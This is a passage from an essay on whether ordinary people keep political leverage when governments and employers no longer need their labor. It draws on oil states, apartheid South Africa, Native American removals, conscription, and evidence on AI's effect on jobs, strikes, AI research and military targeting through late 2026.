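Other studies suggest that oil's political effects depend a good deal on where it is. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* reports Thad Dunning's finding that Latin American dictatorships with oil were more likely to become democratic than those without it. Smith and Waldner (2021), in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, find large differences between regions and a good deal of evidence against any political curse. Masi and Ricciuti, in *Oil discoveries and democracy*, find that discovering oil usually harmed democracy in the long run, but not where democracy was already strong.

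The last finding matters most here because it suggests that oil helps dictators stay in power more than it helps anyone overthrow a democracy. Norway had a parliament, courts and parties long before it had oil, and they decided what to do with the money. People who want to keep their influence after AI replaces their labor would do well to have strong institutions first. But Norwegians also kept working and paying taxes, so their government still needed them.

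### Poverty and political voice

Some writers on AI say that oil states have let their people sink into misery. Irwin, Wu and Barez write that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman "live in abject poverty", and take this as a warning about governments that depend on AI revenue.

Official figures for Saudi Arabia and Oman do not support the claim. The World Bank classes both as high-income countries, with yearly output per person of more than $30,000 in Saudi Arabia and around $20,000 in Oman. The United Nations Development Programme puts both in its top category for human development, which measures schooling, life expectancy and income. People in both countries live about as long as Americans. Averages can hide a good deal of poverty, and many of the worst-off residents are foreign workers, who make up roughly two-fifths of each population, but most citizens are clearly not destitute.

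Venezuela is a weaker example of what Irwin, Wu and Barez have in mind, because its people became poor while mismanagement, low prices and sanctions were destroying much of the country's oil income. A 2021 survey by Venezuelan universities put about three-quarters of the population in extreme poverty. Equatorial Guinea is a better example. Oil made it one of the richest countries in Africa per person, but in 2006 about three-quarters of its people still lived below the national poverty line.

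Saudi citizens lack a say in how they are governed. They have no elected national parliament and may not form political parties. Omanis elect one chamber of a council, but the sultan has the final word. Kuwaitis had an elected parliament with some real power for most of the period since 1963, until the emir dissolved it in 2024 and suspended parts of the constitution. He did not need to take away their subsidized housing or government jobs to do so. A forecast that people will lose political influence can therefore be right even if a forecast that they will become poor is wrong.

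The Saudi government responds to its citizens even without elections. When protests swept the Arab world in 2011, King Abdullah announced about $130 billion of spending on housing, jobs and benefits. He presumably feared unrest, so Saudis had some power to disrupt. They had little say in how he spent the money, and the government banned demonstrations.

The Gulf states come closer than most to the situation people worry AI could create, because their governments can finance themselves without most citizens' labor. But foreigners do much of the work there. Governments can deport foreigners who strike, as the Saudi authorities did in the 1950s, but they cannot run ports and hospitals without some workers. They also rely on citizens for the army and police. A government with AI workers and machine guards would need neither group, and its generosity would depend much more on what its rulers wanted.

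### Colonies that wanted labor and colonies that wanted land

Oil rulers seldom wanted anything their citizens owned, but settlers often wanted what local people owned. Looking more closely at Wright's two cases, South Africa and North America, helps test how much being needed protected people.

For most of the twentieth century, Black workers in South Africa gained very little from their employers' need for their labor. The economist Francis Wilson found in *Labour in the South African Gold Mines* (1972) that the real wages of Black gold miners were no higher in 1969 than in 1911. The mines needed Black miners but not any particular ones, because they recruited across southern Africa. By the early 1970s, about four-fifths of their Black workers came from other countries. When tens of thousands of miners went on strike in 1946, the police forced them back to work within a week and killed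 at least nine of them.

In 1974, Malawi stopped sending miners to South Africa's gold mines after a plane crash killed more than seventy of them, and the next year Mozambique's independence put another large supply of workers in doubt. The mines began to recruit more South Africans and raised wages steeply. A much higher gold price made this easier to afford, so the loss of foreign workers was probably not the only reason. Still, the result is close to what Emerson would have predicted, since the miners did the same work but had become harder to replace.

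Factory workers were gaining leverage at about the same time. In early 1973, at least 60,000 Black workers in and around Durban went on strike, although such strikes were illegal. Employers could not easily dismiss them all, because manufacturing now relied on workers with some training and experience. In 1979 the government allowed Black unions to register, partly hoping to control them. Membership grew quickly, and in 1985 many of the unions formed a national federation, which joined the campaign against apartheid. The unions did not always win. When roughly 300,000 miners struck for three weeks in 1987, the companies dismissed about 50,000 of them and hardly improved their offer.

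Elisabeth Wood argues in *Forging Democracy from Below* (2000) that years of strikes and unrest made apartheid so costly to companies that business leaders came to prefer a negotiated end to it. Other scholars give more weight to foreign sanctions, the township uprisings or the end of the Cold War, which made white South Africans less afraid of communism. These causes are hard to separate. Sanctions worked through outsiders the economy depended on, and the uprisings worked mainly through disruption. But strikes were among the few forms of pressure that the government could not remove without also stopping production.

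Apartheid South Africa also provides a comparison within a single country. In a 1967 circular, the government told officials that Africans who were no longer fit for work or no longer needed in the labor market, including the elderly and women with children, should leave the white areas for the so-called homelands. The Surplus People Project, a group of researchers, estimated that the authorities moved about 3.5 million people between 1960 and 1983. The largest group, more than a million, came from white-owned farms, where tractors and other machinery had reduced the need for tenants. By the end of the 1970s, the government was bargaining with Black factory workers while still expelling people whose work it did not want.

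In North America, settlers mostly wanted the land without the people on it. The Cherokee are the clearest example because they had so much that might have protected them, including farms, a written constitution, a newspaper and treaties with the United States. Northern churches organized petitions against removing them, and in 1830 the House of Representatives passed the removal bill by only 102 votes to 97. Two years later the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory. Georgia ignored the ruling, and President Andrew Jackson did not enforce it. In 1838 soldiers began to drive out about 16,000 Cherokee, of whom perhaps 4,000 died. Many of the planters who took over the land forced enslaved Black people to work it.

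The Cherokee removal suggests that legal rights are not enough. The U.S. Supreme Court recognized the Cherokee's rights, but the people who controlled the soldiers wanted Cherokee land. Northern allies came within a few votes of stopping the removal, so Galtung's chain nearly worked for people whose labor the government did not want.

Native Americans had been in a stronger position when outsiders needed them. In *The Middle Ground* (1991), the historian Richard White describes how the French and the peoples of the Great Lakes had to accommodate each other, because the French wanted furs and military allies and could not simply give orders. Britain and the United States later competed for allies in the same region. After the War of 1812, Britain largely withdrew its support, so the United States no longer had to outbid a rival and Native leaders had much less to bargain with.

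Some groups still had the power to disrupt their rulers' plans. The Lakota and their allies fought the US Army so effectively between 1866 and 1868 that it abandoned three forts in what is now Wyoming and Montana. The peace treaty promised the Lakota the Black Hills. In 1874 an army expedition found gold there, and by 1877 the government had taken the hills. Disruption had protected the land as long as the government stood to gain less from taking it than it would lose in a war. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld more than $100 million in compensation, which the Lakota have refused because they want the land back.

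The two regions differed in population as well as in need. European diseases killed a very large share of Native Americans, whereas Black South Africans remained a large majority, which also gave them more power to disrupt. A case from northern Australia partly avoids this problem. Cattle stations there had long relied on Aboriginal stockmen, whom they paid very little but whose families they let live on the land. After a 1966 ruling required equal wages, many stations replaced the stockmen with fewer workers, fences, trucks and helicopters, and sent the families away. The Gurindji people, who had walked off one station in 1966, campaigned for nine years with the support of trade unions and city dwellers, and the government returned some of their land in 1975. They won it after the cattle industry had started to need them less, but they had help from unions whose members' labor was still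 in demand.

Settlers who removed one people usually needed the labor of another, whether enslaved workers, immigrants or their own children. These new workers had some leverage, even if they rarely used it to help the people they had replaced. An owner who wanted land for data centers, and had machines to build and run them, would have no new workforce to bargain with.

### Conscripts, votes and taxes

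Governments came to need ordinary young men as soldiers much more in the nineteenth century and much less in the late twentieth, and both changes had a lot to do with technology. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), Massimiliano Onorato, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage studied thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. They found that railroads made it possible to move and feed enormous armies, and that accurate long-range weapons later made such armies less useful. If being needed gives people counter-power, conscripts should have gained influence and then lost some of it.

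Britain seems to have extended the vote when it needed its subjects for war. About four in ten British men could not vote before the First World War, and many of them fought in it. In 1918 Parliament gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 and most women over 30, which raised the number of voters from under 8 million to about 21 million. Men who had served could vote at 19. The United States lowered its voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, when it was drafting 18-year-olds to fight in Vietnam.

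But conscription alone did not bring the vote. Russia conscripted millions of men before the revolution without giving them much say in government. Black Americans served in both world wars and still could not vote in much of the South until 1965. Sweden and the Netherlands adopted universal suffrage at about the same time as Britain, though they had stayed out of the war. Both kept conscript armies in case of attack, so the comparison is imperfect, but fear of revolution seems to have mattered more there. In *Conquered or Granted?* (2009), the political scientist Adam Przeworski examined extensions of the vote around the world and concluded that the poor mostly had to fight for it. His evidence suggests that they won it through their power to disrupt.

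The evidence on taxation is stronger. Scheve and Stasavage, in *Taxing the Rich* (2016), compared twenty countries over two centuries. In the United States, the top rate of income tax rose from 7 to 77 percent during the First World War. In Britain, it rose from about 8 percent before the war to 60 percent soon after. Countries that did not mobilize mass armies raised their top rates much less. Governments may have raised taxes simply because wars are expensive, but Scheve and Stasavage reply that large wars fought without mass armies did not lead to such heavy taxes on the rich.

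They attribute the increase to an argument people made at the time, that if the government forces poor men to risk their lives, it is only fair to make rich men pay. This differs from bargaining because the argument could convince other voters without soldiers threatening to stop fighting. But the argument still depended on the government's need for soldiers, since nobody could make it about a war that hardly anyone had to fight.

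Britain stopped calling men up in 1960, the United States ended its draft in 1973, and most of Western Europe followed by 2011. Taxes on the rich also fell. The top American rate dropped from 70 percent in 1973 to 28 percent in 1988. In Britain, however, the top rate on earnings was still 83 percent in the late 1970s, almost twenty years after conscription ended, and came down to 40 percent only in 1988. The end of the draft removed one argument for heavy taxes, but global competition for investment and a change in political ideas probably had more to do with when governments cut them.

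When armies shrank, citizens kept the vote, and most rich countries continued to increase spending on pensions and health care. But citizens lost some influence over decisions about war. In *Drafting Support for War* (2011), Michael Horowitz and Matthew Levendusky report survey experiments in which Americans were less willing to support a war if it would involve a draft. A president with a volunteer army can therefore expect less opposition from people who have no relative in uniform.

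Russia's invasion of Ukraine shows that even a government that badly needs soldiers may not have to offer them political influence. An unpopular call-up in 2022 led hundreds of thousands of men to leave the country. The authorities then relied mainly on volunteers, who were paid more but gained no more say over the war. By 2024, some regions were offering signing bonuses worth more than $20,000.

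Western governments still needed the work and taxes of men their armies no longer wanted. The armies could also come to need these men again, as happened when Sweden brought back conscription in 2017. Robot soldiers would remove that possibility, and if machines had also taken the civilian jobs, the former conscripts would have to defend their votes without military or economic leverage.

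## How far AI has replaced human work and cooperation by the end of 2026

By the end of 2026, no government had replaced its soldiers with robots and no large economy could run without people. AI could still do a good deal of the work that people do at computers, and companies and armies used it widely. Finding out which tasks AI can do is easier than finding out how much power people have lost because of it. Software might be able to do most of what a company's clerks do, but a company that has not set up the software still could not open if all its clerks stayed at home. A courier whose job no machine can do may also have no leverage, because many other people want the job.

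### Tasks that AI can do

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) is probably the most direct test of whether AI can do paid work. It consists of 240 projects, most of which freelancers had already done for clients, in fields such as architecture, game development, data analysis and audio editing. Each project includes a written brief, the necessary files, and the freelancer's finished version. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200, and a few took more than 100 hours. An AI agent gets the brief and the files, and three people decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

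In October 2025, the best agent produced passing work on 2.5 percent of the projects. Some agents handed in corrupted files, or an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported a score of 41.3 percent for the company's newest public model. No other model in its comparison scored above 21.3 percent.

This is a very large rise for thirteen months, but the best model still failed on nearly six projects in ten. The index also excludes physical work, jobs done in a team, and projects that involve dealing with the client, such as tutoring. It covers 23 of the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a large freelance platform, and Mazeika and colleagues warn that even an AI system with a perfect score might do worse than people at the excluded work.

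An individual freelancer who turned down a job was already easy to replace. Cheap AI mainly weakens what freelancers could achieve by refusing together.

### Jobs and wages

The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and the group RAISE US estimated in November 2026 that the United States had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than the trend from 2005 to 2019 would predict (Irwin and Brown, *1m+ missing jobs*, 2026). White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs.

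The researchers caution that AI may not explain all of this. Interest rates had risen, and many companies had hired far too many people during the pandemic. The pre-pandemic trend might not have continued even without AI.

They also say that the workers were missing mostly because companies had hired fewer people, not because they had laid people off. This matters for counter-power because people who were never hired have no work to withhold and no colleagues to strike with. A company that shrinks this way may never face a dispute over it, even if its staff would have fought layoffs.

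Young workers seem to have been hurt most. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used records up to September 2025 from the American payroll company ADP. It found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell 16 percent relative to other occupations, after accounting for changes at each firm. Employment of experienced workers in the same occupations held steady. The losses were mainly in occupations where AI does the work instead of helping someone do it. A Census Bureau working paper, *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), found that new graduates from the most exposed college majors were 5 percentage points less likely to have a job at first and earned 13 percent less, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors.

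Edlich and Slok (2026) found a different pattern in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo. They compared 321 occupations using data on what people ask Claude to do. Real wage growth declined by 6.7 percent in the most exposed occupations after 2023, but employment did not detectably change. Both results could be true, since a fall in the number of 23-year-old workers may hardly affect an occupation's total employment.

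Lower pay without job losses is consistent with workers losing leverage, but the pattern is odd if AI is the cause. Edlich and Slok found the largest decline, 24.3 percent, among service workers and no significant effect among top earners, even though AI mainly does office work. Low-wage workers' pay had also risen unusually fast just after the pandemic, so some slowdown was likely anyway.

Labor's share of income should fall if AI is replacing people throughout the economy. The US government's measure for nonfarm businesses was 53.8 percent in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Estimates of the share depend a good deal on the method, so this figure does not contradict the two-thirds that Korinek and Lockwood use. Most of the decline came too early for AI to have caused it. The share was above 60 percent for most of the second half of the twentieth century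 and had dropped to around 56 percent by the early 2010s. Economists have blamed foreign competition, weaker unions, earlier automation and the growth of a few very profitable companies.

So the share is low, but far above the few percent it reaches in Restrepo's model after computing has grown enormously. At this level, a general strike would still stop the economy within days.

Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents on economic policy, thinks governments should aim to keep workers in demand. Irwin and Brown quote his argument that workers in a tight job market have more offers to choose from and can demand better conditions. He would spend some of the gains from AI on new jobs in caregiving, education and public services rather than rely on cash payments. These jobs would give people another place to work, which cash alone does not, but only for as long as the government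 was willing to pay for them.

### Strikes and contracts

Strikes are better evidence of workers' leverage than employment figures are, because they show what an employer will give up to get people back to work. The Hollywood writers' strike of 2023 was the first big strike in which AI was a central issue. About 11,500 film and television writers stopped work for 148 days. At the start, they had asked for limits on AI, and the studios had offered yearly meetings to discuss technology.

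The writers won a contract under which a studio could not credit AI as a writer or make a writer use it, and had to tell writers if any material it gave them came from AI. If a writer rewrote an AI draft, the studio could not pay less on the grounds that the draft already existed. The contract also covered pay and minimum staffing.

When the striking writers bargained over AI in 2023, the studios could not yet use it to replace them, because no AI system could write a season of television that people would want to watch. The studios relied instead on finished scripts, reality shows and foreign series, which had begun to run short. In July the actors went on strike too, which stopped most of the remaining American production.

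Video game performers were in a weaker position. They struck from July 2024 until June 2025, mainly over AI copies of their voices and movements. Companies could often record other performers or wait, since games take years to make. In May 2025, the makers of *Fortnite* used AI instead of a performer to voice a new Darth Vader character who talked to players. The AI copied the voice of James Earl Jones, who had played Vader and had died the year before. Jones's family had agreed to this. The performers' union filed a legal complaint, arguing that the company should have bargained with it first.

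The contract that ended the strike requires companies to get performers' consent before making digital copies of them. It also lets performers suspend that consent during a strike, so a company can't replace strikers with copies of their own voices. This is a clever answer to the problem that people cannot form a coalition with machines, because a digital copy depends on something that belongs to the worker. The contract probably gives much less protection against a synthetic voice that doesn't resemble anyone in particular.

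American dockworkers limited automation in a similar way. In October 2024 they closed ports from Maine to Texas for three days, and in February 2025 they ratified a six-year contract that raised wages by 62 percent, banned fully automated equipment and attached job guarantees to some partly automated cranes. Machines that can unload ships were already working in Rotterdam and in Long Beach, California, but installing them takes years, so they couldn't help employers with ships waiting offshore. It also helped the dockworkers that Donald Trump publicly sided with them against automation shortly before he returned to the presidency.

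Employers sometimes overestimate how ready AI is to replace their workers. In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it was cutting 45 customer service jobs because an AI voice system had reduced the number of calls. The workers' union took the matter to the national labor tribunal, saying that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and having managers answer phones. The bank apologized in August and let the workers keep their jobs. The union won mainly because the bank still needed the workers, and the union could not expect to win with the same argument if the system worked.

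Other workers have tried to negotiate terms before their employers bring in robots. In January 2026 the union at Hyundai, the South Korean carmaker, declared that no humanoid robot would enter its plants without an agreement. This was a serious threat because the union can stop Hyundai's main factories. But Hyundai planned to begin using the robots in 2028 at a plant in the US state of Georgia, where the Korean union has no members.

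AI has also given some workers more leverage. SK Hynix, another South Korean company, makes memory chips that the leading AI processors need and very few other companies can produce. In September 2025, after its workers threatened to strike, the company agreed to put 10 percent of its operating profit into their bonuses and removed the cap on individual bonuses. Restrepo would predict such gains for people whose work AI needs but cannot yet do.

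The employers in these disputes mostly lacked a good substitute for the workers when they made concessions. The workers used their remaining leverage to slow down their replacement or get paid for it. But such contracts expire. The dockworkers' contract runs only until 2030, and they will then have to defend its ban on automation with whatever leverage they have left. Workers in general could also achieve less than these groups, which had strong unions or made something scarce. Freelance translators had lost much of their income to AI by 2025 without striking, since few of them had a common employer to strike against.

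### The people who build AI

AI researchers have had more leverage than almost any other employees. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to resign and join Microsoft. Altman was back within five days. The employees had leverage because hardly anyone else could do their work and Microsoft had offered to hire them.

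In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies made a much milder collective statement, which had 1,134 signatures when it appeared (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) warned that companies might soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" such development. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that it asked for preparations and did not call for a slowdown now.

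Some of the signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, were hardly subordinates. The letter says that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, which explains why the signatories appealed to the government instead of their employers. In this they resemble resisters who turn to a more influential third party. They did not threaten to withhold anything, though unlike most resisters they could also have caused their employers a lot of trouble by refusing to work.

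Whether they will still be able to do so depends on how much of the research AI takes over. The evaluation group METR published the best available evidence in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

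The central estimate, based on a combined score from many benchmarks, was a rate 1.9 times as high as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic would have had good reason to give its faster researchers more computing power for their experiments, and that accounting for this brings AI's share of the acceleration below half.

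Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that even doubling the rate of progress would require AI to help researchers much more than twofold, because their work is only one of the things that improve a model. Better models come from better methods and from more computing for training. If computing for training grows no faster than before, methods have to improve roughly two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing for experiments. If these matter equally, the amount of work has to rise by the square of the improvement, or four to nine times. Because the easiest discoveries come first, the figure by now should be higher, perhaps ten. Anthropic's staff informally put it at about twelve.

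A tenfold increase tells us surprisingly little about employees' leverage, because it depends on how AI provides the increase. Tadepalli uses a formula in which progress in methods is proportional to

labor^0.55 × computing^0.45.

Suppose AI has raised research labor from 100 units to 1,000. It might have done this by making each person ten times as productive, in which case no research gets done without them. Or it might do 900 units by itself while people go on doing 100. The table shows how much the rate of progress changes in each case if people walk out and computing power stays the same.

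| How AI helps | Half the staff leave | All the staff leave |
|---|---|---|
| It makes each person ten times as productive | −32% | −100% |
| It does nine-tenths of the work by itself | −3% | −6% |

In the first row, AI has left the staff's leverage proportionally unchanged and made each hour of refusal more expensive. In the second row, AI has removed nearly all of that leverage, although the company's output before the walkout is the same in both rows.

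At the time of the assessment, Anthropic seems to have been nearer the first row. According to Bot Mutiny, METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training models, though researchers described signs that it might soon. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes a forecast that extends Anthropic's internal figures. In that forecast, Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027, and nearly full automation is plausible by the end of that year. The forecast assumes that a short, steep trend will continue, but if it is even roughly right, the people who build AI may have a year or two left in which a walkout would matter.

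A walkout would also need to cover several companies to slow AI research. If half of Anthropic's researchers resigned and went to OpenAI, Anthropic would suffer but AI research would go on much as before. The 2023 revolt at OpenAI worked partly because the staff could move to a competitor, but threatening to do that is useless to people who want every company to slow down.

### Whose cooperation governments need

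The US military's Maven targeting system began in 2017 as a project to have AI look through drone video, with Google as a contractor. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against the project and around a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse. The employees had power over Google, which could not easily replace them, but much less over the Pentagon, which turned to other companies. Palantir, a data analysis company, later built the system the military uses now.

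Maven reduces the number of people needed to choose targets. In *Building the Tech Coalition*, a 2024 study for Georgetown University, Emelia Probasco reported that an American army unit using Maven in exercises could do with about 20 people what had taken some 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Most of the 2,000 would never have refused an order, but each could have noticed a mistake, asked a question or slowed things down, which is the kind of implicit influence Kulveit and colleagues describe.

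The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026 was a much larger test. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* reported in November that Maven had helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, unheeded warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, and Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

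Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that a human makes the final decision on each strike. The government therefore still needed officers to approve targets, pilots and missile crews to carry out the strikes, and people to load and repair the weapons. Any of them could have refused. But an officer with a minute or two per target can do little more than trust the list.

Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time, even though the company was in a dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic had asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might endanger national security. OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks within hours of the break.

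The dispute shows that such a company has some leverage, but only for a limited time. The military gave itself six months to remove Claude, which suggests that Claude was hard to replace at short notice. Over a longer period, however, the military could turn to other suppliers, and it could punish Anthropic in the meantime. On September 25, 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. According to a November analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. The government therefore treated the possibility that a supplier might refuse as a reason to do without that supplier.

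Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. In August, a court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. So the courts give the company some protection, as long as the government obeys their rulings.

The government has other ways of controlling AI companies. Fortune (2026) reports that export controls led to two of Anthropic's models being fully suspended for several weeks, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and restrict access to it. At the end of 2026, a handful of AI companies depended on the American government's permission at least as much as the government depended on them. Emerson would call this a relation of high mutual dependence. Ordinary citizens have a part in it only through their votes and the data center permits they can refuse.

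### Missing evidence about refusal

Most research on AI and work is about which tasks AI can do or how many people have jobs. Even these data have gaps. Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn’t keeping up with jobs* argues that standard statistics are poor at capturing jobs created by new technologies. There is much less data on what happens when people refuse to work.

A useful measure for any job would be how long the employer could keep operating if everyone who did it stopped at once, and what that would cost. The US government counts large strikes and the working days lost in them, but not how much of the work machines did during them. Its figures would be the same for a bank that kept 90 percent of its services running through a strike and a bank that had to close, if the same number of people walked out for the same length of time.

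One measure in the Remote Labor Index comes somewhat closer. Mazeika and colleagues calculate how much less all 240 projects would cost if a client used AI wherever it does acceptable work for less than the freelancer charged. If a $200 job costs $10 with AI, a freelancer gains no power over the client by refusing it. But they do not count the cost of checking whether the AI's work is acceptable, which someone must do for every project as long as AI fails on more than half of them. They also don't account for how a mass strike could raise the price of computing.

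Governments are even harder to study. It would help to know how many people have to act before an order to shut down a newspaper or bomb a town takes effect, how many of them could stop it, and how quickly the government could replace those who refused. Probasco's comparison of 20 people with 2,000 is a rare example of such a figure, but it covers only the choice of targets, and armed forces have good reasons to keep the rest secret.

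METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Bot Mutiny lists details of the remaining bottlenecks in research among the things METR saw but could not describe. Those details would probably be the best available guide to which people an AI company still needs.
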